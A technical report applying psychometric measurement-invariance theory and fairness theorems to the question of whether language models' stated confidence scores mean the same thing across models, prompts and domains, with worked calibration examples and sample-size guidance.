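# Testing whether AI confidence scores mean the same thing across models, prompts and domains

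## What stated confidence is and what it means for scores to be comparable

A language model's stated confidence is its reply when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The reply may be a percentage, a word, or a yes or no. Developers use these confidence scores to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person for checking, and they often compare scores from different models, prompts or subjects. Psychometrics, the study of how to build and check tests and questionnaires, has long dealt with the same problem in people, where researchers need to know when equal scores from different groups mean the same thing.

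Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and attach "90%" to every answer. Model A gets 92 right and Model B gets 70. Luck alone would almost never produce a gap that wide. A user who accepts every answer scored 90% or above accepts 8 errors from A and 30 from B, and cannot tell from the scores which model is more accurate.

### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest prompt asks the model for a number from 0 to 100, while others offer a choice of words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and the answer it gave earlier, then asks for one of ten labels, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

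A prompt can also ask a model to decide whether to answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offered five small models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. The choice to answer is therefore a crude confidence score, and it may not agree with a stated number. When the same models had to give a number, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, but the model passed in 26.8% of those cases.

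Token probability is a different kind of score. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Combining the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives a measure of how likely the model was to produce that exact string. This is not quite the chance that the answer is true, since the probability of a correct answer with three common spellings is split among them. The score also depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer.

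Some methods fall between the two. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes early work that had a model check its own answer and measured the probability of a token such as "True", and other work that fine-tuned GPT-3 to write its confidence as a percentage. Most commercial systems do not expose token probabilities, which partly explains why researchers ask models to state their confidence instead.

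Measuring agreement between repeated samples doesn't require access to the model's internals either. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers match. The weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew three extra answers from each of two models for 100 trivia questions. All three extra answers matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

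### Calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, which is 0.92 for model A and 0.70 for model B. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy. It is 0.20 for B and −0.02 for A, which means A is slightly underconfident.

A calibration curve plots accuracy at each level of stated confidence. If a model is right on 55% of the answers it marks "60%" and on 70% of those it marks "90%", its curve runs through (0.60, 0.55) and (0.90, 0.70). A perfectly calibrated model's curve would follow the diagonal.

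Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the curve down to one number. Sort the N answers into bins by stated confidence. For each bin b, take the number of answers n_b, their accuracy acc_b and their average confidence conf_b. Then:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.50. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. Models A and B fill only one bin each, so their ECEs are simply the gaps between confidence and accuracy in those bins, 0.02 and 0.20.

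Two features of the ECE formula cause problems in comparisons. First, it uses absolute values, so ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that is 0.10 too confident on half its answers and 0.10 too cautious on the other half has an ECE of 0.10 but no net overconfidence. Second, ECE depends on the number of bins. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues, using 10 bins instead of 15 lowered the ECE of one signal from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same 842 questions.

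AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), by contrast, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If the correct answers have scores of 95 and 80 and the wrong ones 85 and 60, the correct answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance.

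Model A's AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it gives every answer the same confidence score. It is very nearly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding its eight mistakes. AUROC also doesn't measure what a given score means. If ten points are subtracted from every score a model gives, its AUROC stays the same, even though "90%" now means what "100%" did before.

The same split between the two measures appears in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, taken from word labels, with agreement among ten samples. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. But it had only half the resolution, which measures how far accuracy in each bin differs from overall accuracy. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite ordering, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence in their two models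 and only 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. However, their agreement score was coarse because it used only three extra samples, and their AUROCs were estimated from only 17 errors in total. These results therefore don't establish that either signal is better in general.

### Measurement invariance

Everything so far relates a score to whether the answer was correct. Psychometrics adds a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the score should express. On this view, a stated "90%" should express a latent certainty, just as answers to a life-satisfaction questionnaire should express life satisfaction.

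There is some evidence that language models have an internal state that deserves to be called confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They copied the model's internal activations from the position just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence answer. Stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer did not change. Such activations also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The stated score in that model therefore seems to draw on an internal evaluation of the answer. For now, it is a modelling assumption that other models have the same internal evaluation, or that a single number can summarise it.

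The standard definition of comparable measurement comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credited it to a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh. A score X is measurement invariant with respect to V if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v.

Here X is the observed score, W is the latent variable behind it, V is group membership (Meredith had attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity in mind), and F is the distribution of scores. The condition holds when, among respondents with the same level of the latent variable, knowing someone's group does not help predict the score. For stated confidence, this means that answers with equal latent certainty must receive the same distribution of scores in every context. A context is any condition under which someone collects scores and then compares or pools them, such as a model, prompt, rating scale,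 subject or language.

The definition allows groups to have different averages, since people in one country may really be more satisfied than people in another. It also does not depend on correctness. Models A and B could turn certainty into percentages in exactly the same way and still get 92 and 70 answers right, if B's latent certainty were high on questions it gets wrong. The models would then lack predictive invariance, the separate property that equal stated confidence goes with equal accuracy.

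Full invariance asks a lot, so researchers divide it into levels and test them in order, holding more of the measurement model equal at each step. The usual model for an item on a questionnaire is a straight line:

item score = intercept + slope × latent variable + noise

When researchers give a life-satisfaction questionnaire in two countries, configural invariance holds if the same items reflect the same underlying thing in both. It would fail if a question about income tracked satisfaction in one country and social standing in the other. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, meaning that a given rise in satisfaction changes the answer to each item by as much in one country as in the other. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so that equally satisfied people give the same answers on average in both countries. It would fail if people in one country tended to give more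 modest answers, even if everything else matched.

*Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) illustrates this with invented numbers for a maths test. If the slope is 1 in the United States and 0.5 in Japan, and both intercepts are zero, an item score of 2 corresponds to a latent score of 2 for an American student and 4 for a Japanese student. If both slopes are 1 but the intercepts are 2 in the United States and 4 in Japan, an item score of 5 corresponds to a latent score of 3 for the American student and 1 for the Japanese student. Researchers can compare differences and correlations across groups when the slopes are equal, but to compare averages they also need equal intercepts.

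They then tested real results from a 1999 international maths study, comparing all 21 pairs of seven countries. Every pair passed the configural test and 19 passed the metric test, but only seven passed the scalar test. Those seven were all pairs of culturally similar countries, and no pairing of an East Asian country with the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand passed. This is discouraging because reading "90%" the same way everywhere requires the scalar level. Meredith argued that fairness requires a still stricter level, with equal noise as well, but most applied work does not go that far.

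When the answers are ordered categories, thresholds replace intercepts. A threshold is the level of the latent variable at which a respondent moves up to the next category. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of soldiers who filled in a post-traumatic stress questionnaire before and after deployment to Afghanistan or Iraq. The soldiers' thresholds had shifted between the two, which made it virtually impossible to compare their scores. Two language models with the same latent certainty could likewise give different answers, because one switches from "Highly likely" to "Almost certain" at a lower level of certainty than the other.

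### Differential item functioning

A questionnaire can work well overall and still contain a few bad items. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if groups respond to it differently after being matched on what it should measure. For example, a vocabulary question has DIF if people from different groups with equally large vocabularies do differently on it, but not if one group does worse only because its members know fewer words in general. Newsom (2025), in teaching slides on psychological measurement, gives the examples of "regatta", which richer students are more likely to know, and "cricket", which is a sport in England and an insect in the United States.

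DIF is uniform when the gap between groups has the same direction and size at every level of the matching variable. For example, if low, middle and high scorers in one group get an item right 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and those in another group 30%, 50% and 70%, the gap is a uniform ten points. If the second group instead got it right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, the gap would widen with ability and the DIF would be non-uniform. The two kinds of DIF correspond to different levels of invariance. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)*, which compares American veterans with non-veterans, explains that unequal intercepts produce uniform DIF and unequal slopes produce non-uniform DIF.

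Test makers built these tools under some pressure. *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing* dates that pressure to the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers and courts began to examine whether American admissions and employment tests were fair. Zieky (2011), in *The Origins of Procedures for Using Differential Item Functioning Statistics*, covers later events at Educational Testing Service, including the Golden Rule case, a lawsuit over insurance licensing exams. Invariance testing arose with less controversy from factor analysis, the statistics of how items vary together. Van De Schoot and colleagues trace it to a 1971 paper by Jöreskog. By the time of Meredith's paper, researchers had begun to combine the two approaches. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used methods from both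 to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable.

### From groups of people to contexts

To apply all this to stated confidence, put contexts in place of groups of people, and scores on questions in place of test responses.

| In Meredith's definition | Questionnaire for people | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| X, the observed score | a person's answer to an item | the confidence a model states for its answer to a question |
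| W, the latent variable | life satisfaction | latent certainty |
| V, the group | country | context |

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) made a substitution of this kind for right and wrong answers, with about 100 language models as the test takers and translations of the same benchmark questions as the groups. To put the languages on one scale, they used the most stable quarter of the questions as anchor items, which they assumed to work alike in every language. They then looked for other questions that translation had made harder or easier than the overall effect of the language could explain, and traced much of the instability to particular items. The ranking of the maths questions by difficulty was fairly stable across 11 languages, with a concordance of 0.53, where 1 means identical rankings. The ranking by discrimination, which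 corresponds to the slope, was much less stable, with a concordance of 0.19. The study is evidence that the method can be applied to language models, but it did not collect stated confidence, so it does not show how stable their confidence scores would be.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models, since developers fine-tune them on different data and to different degrees. They also point out that substituting models for people leaves open whether a model counts as an individual or a population. Dhar and colleagues treat each model as one test taker among a hundred. The comparison of A with B instead treats each model as a group, with its 100 answers in place of people. Those answers all come from a single system, so a method that assumes independent respondents may overstate how much they show.

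## Deciding what the comparison has to support

A developer who accepts every answer with a stated confidence of 90% or more needs to know how often those answers are right. A researcher who reports that one model is more certain than another is making a claim about latent certainty, which doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. Scores can be suitable for one of these purposes but not the other.

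### Two kinds of invariance

The developer needs predictive invariance, which means that "90%" goes with the same accuracy everywhere. Keep X for stated confidence, W for latent certainty and V for the context, and let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Predictive invariance holds if

P(Y = 1 | x, v) = P(Y = 1 | x) for all x and v.

The researcher needs measurement invariance, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), which means that answers with the same latent certainty w have the same distribution of scores x, whatever the model, prompt or domain v. Predictive invariance instead compares outcomes among answers with the same score.

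Predictive invariance is also a weaker requirement than calibration. If answers marked "90%" are right 70% of the time in every context, the scores are badly calibrated but still predictively invariant, so the same correction works everywhere.

Many psychologists seem to have treated measurement invariance and selection invariance as nearly the same property. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) suggests two mistakes behind this. One is to treat the outcome a test predicts, such as job success, as the latent attribute the test measures. The other is to assume that if a given score predicts the same outcome in two groups, a given outcome must also predict the same score.

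With language models, the first mistake amounts to treating correctness as latent certainty, although a model can be certain of a wrong answer. Its stated score can also differ from both its certainty and its correctness. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates accuracy from a model's internal activations and steers the stated confidence towards that estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, so the activations held information about accuracy that was missing from the stated scores.

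### Why unequal accuracy matters

Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with the second mistake. Suppose a model can only answer "high" or "low" when asked for its confidence. In two contexts, it gives "high" to 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first context and 0.4 in the second. If a is accuracy, h₁ the share of correct answers marked "high" and h₀ the share of wrong answers marked "high", then

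P(correct | "high") = a·h₁ / (a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₀).

The probability that an answer scored "high" is correct is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.08), or 89%, in the first context and 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.24), or 57%, in the second. "High" therefore means something different to a user in each context, even though scores depend on correctness in the same way in both.

The calculation is simpler in odds. A "high" doubles the odds that an answer is right, because correct answers get it twice as often as wrong ones. The odds rise from 4 to 8 in the first context and from 2/3 to 4/3 in the second. A "low" divides the odds by three, which takes them from 4 to 4/3 in the first context. An answer marked "low" in the first context is therefore as likely to be right as one marked "high" in the second, but someone who accepts every "high" and rejects every "low" would reject the first answer and accept the second.

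If the model still gives "high" to 80% of its correct answers in the second context, it can give "high" to only about 7% of its wrong ones, rather than 40%, for the label to be as reliable there as in the first.

Researchers can also run the calculation the other way. One method in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other model's, because accuracy differences distort comparisons of ECE. In the example, this halves the weight of each correct answer in the first context and triples the weight of each wrong one. The 0.64 becomes 0.32, the 0.08 becomes 0.24, and the share of "high" answers that are right falls to 57%.

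None of this involves latent certainty. The example keeps the relation between correctness and scores fixed, which is a different assumption from measurement invariance.

### What happens when measurement invariance holds

A second example adds latent certainty, with just two levels. In both contexts, answers at the upper level are right 90% of the time and answers at the lower level 50% of the time. The model gives a confidence score of 90% to 80% of upper-level answers and 20% of lower-level ones, again in both contexts. Measurement invariance holds by construction, and latent certainty has the same relationship to accuracy in both. The contexts differ only in the share of answers at the upper level, which is 80% in the first and 20% in the second.

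In the first context, upper-level answers marked "90%" make up 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of all answers, and lower-level answers marked "90%" make up 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. About 94% of the "90%" answers are therefore upper-level, and their overall accuracy is 88%. In the second context the two shares are both 0.16, and the accuracy is 70%. Predictive invariance fails even though noise is the measurement's only flaw. If the model said "90%" for all upper-level answers and no others, those answers would be right 90% of the time in both contexts.

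The same thing happens on a continuous scale. Suppose that a score equals latent certainty plus noise, that both are normally distributed, and that the noise has the same variance in every context. Let ρ be the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from latent certainty, and let μ_v be the average latent certainty in context v. If latent certainty varies equally within each context, ρ is the same in all of them, and the average latent certainty of answers with score x is

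E(W | x, v) = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ_v.

The less reliable the score, the more the best estimate of latent certainty depends on the context's average. If two contexts have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, and the score's reliability is 0.75 in both, answers with the same score will differ between contexts by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 in average latent certainty. They will also differ in accuracy if accuracy rises with latent certainty in the same way in both contexts.

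The psychometrician Roger Millsap worked out the general result in papers published in 1997 and 2007. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) summarises the 1997 paper. When two groups have different latent averages, a test that shows predictive invariance must have measurement bias, and a test with measurement invariance will generally predict outcomes differently in the two groups.

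The theorem assumes the common factor model, in which one latent variable explains how the measures vary together, and it excludes some unusual cases. Stated confidence fits these assumptions poorly because it is bounded and correctness is binary. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the two kinds of invariance conflict for every confidence score, but the two-level example shows that they can conflict without a linear model.

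Measurement invariance and equal prediction can also both fail. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, describe Millsap's result as if one must hold whenever the other fails. That claim is stronger than what Borsboom reports and does not fit their own data well. They studied admissions test scores and first-year grades at 176 American colleges. For the maths test, they rejected measurement invariance in 74.5% of comparisons between Black and white students and 29.9% of those between Hispanic and white students. Differences in prediction were more common where they found measurement bias. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant gaps in prediction stopped being significant once the analysis allowed for measurement error. Noise like that in the example probably explains some of the gaps, but most remained significant.

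A difference between two calibration curves is therefore weak evidence of a difference in measurement. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which prediction lines have different intercepts even though measurement is invariant. Matching curves don't establish that measurement is the same, either. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that checks based only on observed measures cannot, in general, establish that measurement bias is present or absent. Comparing calibration curves is such a check, because stated confidence and correctness are both observed measures.

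Borsboom and his co-authors think psychologists should choose measurement invariance over predictive invariance when they can't have both. Otherwise, they argue, an intelligence test could count as unbiased even if equally intelligent people from different ethnic groups had different expected scores. They also object that the choice of which outcome to predict, and when to measure it, is partly arbitrary. That objection is weaker for a trivia question with a known answer. Predictive invariance seems the better choice for a developer who only wants to limit errors.

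### What the fairness theorems add

The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Defenders replied that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both findings could be true, because the overall rate of reoffending in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

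Her argument rests on an equation that also applies to accepting answers above a cutoff:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For confidence scores, p is accuracy and PPV is the share of accepted answers that are correct. FPR is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and FNR is the share of correct answers that the user rejects. Suppose a developer wants 90% of accepted answers to be correct and 80% of correct answers to be accepted. If accuracy is 0.8, the developer can meet both goals while accepting 36% of wrong answers, but if accuracy is 0.4, only 6%. Unless the cutoff accepts no wrong answers, contexts with different accuracy can't have the same PPV, FPR and FNR. The equation follows from the definitions, without assumptions about latent certainty or the shape of any distribution.

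Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not involve a cutoff. Applied to stated confidence, their three conditions are calibration in each context, the same average confidence for correct answers in both contexts, and the same average confidence for wrong answers in both. All three can hold only if accuracy is the same in both contexts or prediction is perfect.

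A short calculation shows why. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average confidence on correct and wrong answers. In a calibrated context, average confidence equals accuracy, so p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = m₀/(1 − m₁).

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both contexts, accuracy must be the same too, unless m₁ = 1, where the division fails. In that case m₀ has to be 0, so the model gives 100% to every correct answer and 0% to every wrong one.

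Chouldechova uses "calibration" in a weaker sense, for what this report calls predictive invariance. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't remove the conflict, since Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that scores can nearly meet all three only if accuracy is nearly equal across contexts or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) finds that the amount of fairness a model has to give up to keep its predictive power rises with the difference between the groups' base rates. The base rate here is accuracy, so the conflict should be milder between contexts of similar difficulty than between an easy one and a hard one.

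These theorems sort cases by outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffended or an answer was right. Borsboom and colleagues instead sort them by the latent variable. They assume measurement invariance and a single cutoff on the scores, and call a candidate suitable if the latent ability is above some level. When two groups differ only in average ability, a larger share of the accepted candidates is suitable in the stronger group, and the test also accepts a larger share of that group's suitable candidates. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected some errors in the paper and extended its results from normal distributions to a broader family, although the second difference disappears for some distributions. For confidence scores, a "suitable" answer would be one with high latent certainty, which may still be wrong, so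 the result doesn't directly show how many accepted answers are correct.

### How pooling hides errors

Predictive invariance also matters when someone combines contexts to get a single calibration figure. For example, two contexts might each have 100 answers, all marked "80%", with accuracy of 90% in the first and 70% in the second. Together, 160 of the 200 answers are right, which is 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0 even though each context has an ECE of 0.10.

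Pooling can hide errors in this way, but it can't create them. In each bin, the pooled gap between accuracy and confidence is a weighted average of the gaps in the separate contexts, so positive and negative gaps partly cancel before the formula takes the absolute value. If every context uses the same bins, the pooled ECE therefore can't be larger than the average of the separate ECEs, weighted by the number of answers. The two are equal only if no bin contains gaps in opposite directions.

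*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) reports such cancellation in a model that assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of options. On about 20,000 test items from 11 sources, the largest of three models had a pooled ECE of 0.016, but its average ECE was 0.035 when calculated separately for each source. The model was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar, so pooling tasks hid more than half of its calibration error. Pooling languages within a task hid little, because the gap between confidence and accuracy on matched questions in 26 languages varied by about as much as chance would produce. The paper comes from the model's developer. It also uses option probabilities, so stated confidence may behave differently.

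Contexts whose calibration errors cancel out may not match any label in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trained a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors of neighbouring inputs. They tested 12 models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than in the data as a whole, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. This study, too, used the models' probabilities rather than stated scores. Still, the result suggests that separate calibration curves for each subject or language may miss large groups of badly calibrated answers.

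Large calibration errors are sometimes limited to a few cases. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a separate program that uses a coding agent's first steps to predict whether it will succeed. Cao corrected the predictions for differences in the agents' success rates, much as Bayes' rule would suggest. After this correction, the typical difference in calibration error between two agents was only 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. But success predictions for GPT-5 mini were still off by about 0.14, and failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 0.11. Different success rates could not explain these two errors, and an average would have hidden them. Cao did not find the same pattern on a second benchmark.

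However, errors don't always cancel when contexts are pooled. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), average confidence was higher than accuracy on every dataset, though by varying amounts. Pooling overconfident contexts gives an ECE that is clearly bad but may not match the ECE of any of them. If every answer is given with 80% confidence and two equally large contexts have accuracies of 70% and 50%, the pooled ECE is 0.20, while the separate values are 0.10 and 0.30.

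### What each use requires

Sühr and colleagues call measurement invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. That is right for claims about a latent variable, but many uses of confidence scores don't involve such claims.

| Use | Invariance needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers within one context | None across contexts | Only the order of scores within the context matters. |
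| Comparing correlations with latent certainty | Metric | A constant shift in scores doesn't affect a correlation, but a change in slope can alter how much of the score is noise. |
| Comparing mean confidence as a measure of latent certainty | Scalar | A higher intercept or lower thresholds raise the average score even if latent certainty is the same. |
| Applying one cutoff | Predictive, for all scores above the cutoff | Otherwise the same score carries a different risk of error in each context. |
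| Pooling for one calibration figure | Predictive, for all scores | Otherwise errors in opposite directions can cancel, and the pooled curve may fit no context. |

Two of these rows need qualification. Metric invariance is enough for correlations estimated with a latent-variable model, but correlations between raw scores and something else, such as answer length, also depend on reliability, because noisier scores give weaker correlations. Comparing mean confidence requires scalar invariance only when the mean stands for latent certainty, and calculating overconfidence requires no invariance.

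A single cutoff can also produce different error rates even when predictive invariance holds perfectly. Chouldechova points out that this happens when scores above the cutoff are distributed differently. Suppose answers marked "80%" and "95%" are right exactly that often in two contexts, and a user accepts both. If 90 of 100 accepted answers in the first context are marked "95%", then 93.5% of them are right on average. If only 10 of 100 are in the second, the figure is 81.5%. Every accepted answer still has at least an 80% chance of being right, but a developer who has promised a fixed overall error rate needs to check it in each context. Imam chose a cutoff that kept errors within 5% on one part of an English test suite, but on another part the error rate was 8.9%.

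## Collecting and screening the data

If two models answer different questions, a gap between their calibration curves may come from the questions rather than the models. The simplest way to prevent this is to give both models the same questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit of 15 small open models, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) drew 500 questions from each of five benchmarks and used the same questions for every model and prompt.

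Shared questions aren't always available, for instance when a company wants to compare two models that have served different customers. The company can then give both models a smaller set of extra questions to use as anchor items. It should include more of them than the analysis needs, since some will probably work differently in the two contexts. Translated questions can link languages in the same way. Subjects are harder to link, because no question belongs to both law and chemistry. The same models can answer both sets of questions, but a difference between subjects may still reflect a difference in difficulty.

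### Changing one thing at a time

A comparison is easiest to interpret when the contexts differ in only one respect. Kim and Kang could ensure this for token probabilities by holding each answer fixed. This is harder with stated confidence because a new prompt usually changes the answers too.

Changing the prompt can also cause scoring errors. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step, measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell by 72–88%. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring program read only the first character of each reply, and the replies now began with a sentence instead of the answer. Searching the same replies for a final answer recovered about 94% of the loss. Anyone comparing calibration between those prompts would have mistaken the scoring errors for severe overconfidence.

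Models also come with different default instructions. Kim and Kang kept these defaults, which were long for one family of models, a single line for another and absent for two more. That is the right choice for someone who will use the models with their defaults, but a researcher who wants to attribute a difference to the models themselves should give them all the same instructions.

The model version and output settings have to stay fixed until data collection is complete for every context, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The software used to run an open model can also affect its scores. Kim and Kang found that one model's token scores changed with the padding used to process several inputs together, so they scored its inputs one at a time.

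The layout of a conversation can shift a model's stated confidence. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), models received the same clues either over several turns or as a summary in one prompt. Accuracy differed by less than a point on average, but on one guessing task, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 87 over several turns and 73 with the summary.

Repeated runs show how much a score varies when nothing else changes. This noise lowers reliability, and a researcher can estimate it only if the output settings allow some randomness. Each run should start a new conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence changed differently when the repeats were in one conversation than when they were independent. The differences for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not statistically significant.

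### Asking for the answer and the confidence together or apart

A model can state its confidence before it answers, in the same reply as the answer, or in response to a later prompt. *CALIBER* (2026) defines confidence before answering as the probability of being correct given only the question, and confidence after answering as that probability given the reasoning and answer as well. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 samples per subject area. Confidence after answering was usually better calibrated and predicted correctness better, but the gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics.

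Asking for an answer and a confidence rating in one reply can make the answers less accurate. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. Five of them got 59–76% right when the prompt asked for confidence as a percentage, but less than 5% right when it asked for one of ten verbal labels. This may be because the verbal-label prompt referred to "the answer above" before the model had given one.

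Activations in a small Qwen model also provide some evidence that answering and rating interfere with each other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compared the direction in the model's activations associated with high stated confidence with the direction associated with high accuracy. The two were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, where 1 means the same direction) and opposed when it answered and rated in one reply (down to −0.63). However, the model produced no answer in the rating-only condition, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of combining the tasks from the effect of having an answer to rate.

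Asking for confidence in a later prompt avoids this interference, but the researcher then has to decide how to show the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) shows the model the question and its own answer, along with any reasoning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models by presenting identical answers as either the model's own or the user's. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. The difference was 1.5 points for one model and 35 for another, so this choice could change which of two models looks more confident. Researchers should therefore present answers the same way in every context, preferably the way they will be presented when people rely on the scores.

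### What counts as a respondent

With language models, what counts as a respondent and what counts as an item depend on what the researcher wants to know.

| Aim | Groups | Respondents | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether two models express certainty in the same way | Models | Answers | Ways of asking for confidence, such as a number and a word |
| Find questions that work differently after translation | Languages | Models | Questions |
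| Find questions on which a new prompt changes one model's confidence | Prompts | Repeated runs | Questions |

The first design needs more than one confidence score per answer, because one score isn't enough to estimate how several items reflect the same latent certainty. Even with thousands of runs, the data for the third design may cover only one model.

The distinction matters most for claims about language models in general. Suppose a researcher wants the average accuracy of answers marked "90%", and that this accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.10 around a mean of 0.8. If M models each give n such answers, and answers from the same model are otherwise independent, the standard error of the average is

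√(0.10²/M + 0.16/(Mn)).

Here 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome. Five models with 5,000 answers each give a standard error of 0.045, and more questions can't bring it below 0.0447. Ten models with 500 answers each give 0.032. For this reason, Karmakar and Chatterjee note that their confidence intervals don't cover what would happen with a different sample of models. If the claim is only about the five models tested, the 0.0447 limit doesn't apply and more questions keep reducing the error.

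### How many answers a test needs

To compare two contexts at one level of stated confidence, let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies the test should be able to tell apart, and p̄ their average. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent answers in each context is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

With accuracies of 90% and 80%, this gives 199 answers per context. Telling 90% from 85% takes 686.

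These are answers at a single confidence level, so the number of questions needed can be much larger. If a model marks only 5% of its answers "60%", it must answer about 4,000 questions to produce 199 of them. Asking the same questions in both contexts can reduce the number needed, but the benefit is limited because a question marked "60%" in one context may be marked "90%" in the other.

The researcher needs more answers when questions come in clusters. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. With m answers per cluster and a correlation of r between the outcomes of two answers in a cluster, the researcher multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r. For ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the required number rises from 199 to 379.

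Repeated runs of the same question also form a cluster. If a researcher asks every question five times and the outcomes correlate at 0.8, the multiplier is 4.2. The test then needs 836 answers from 168 different questions, only 31 fewer questions than if the researcher asked each one once.

### Missing and unparseable scores

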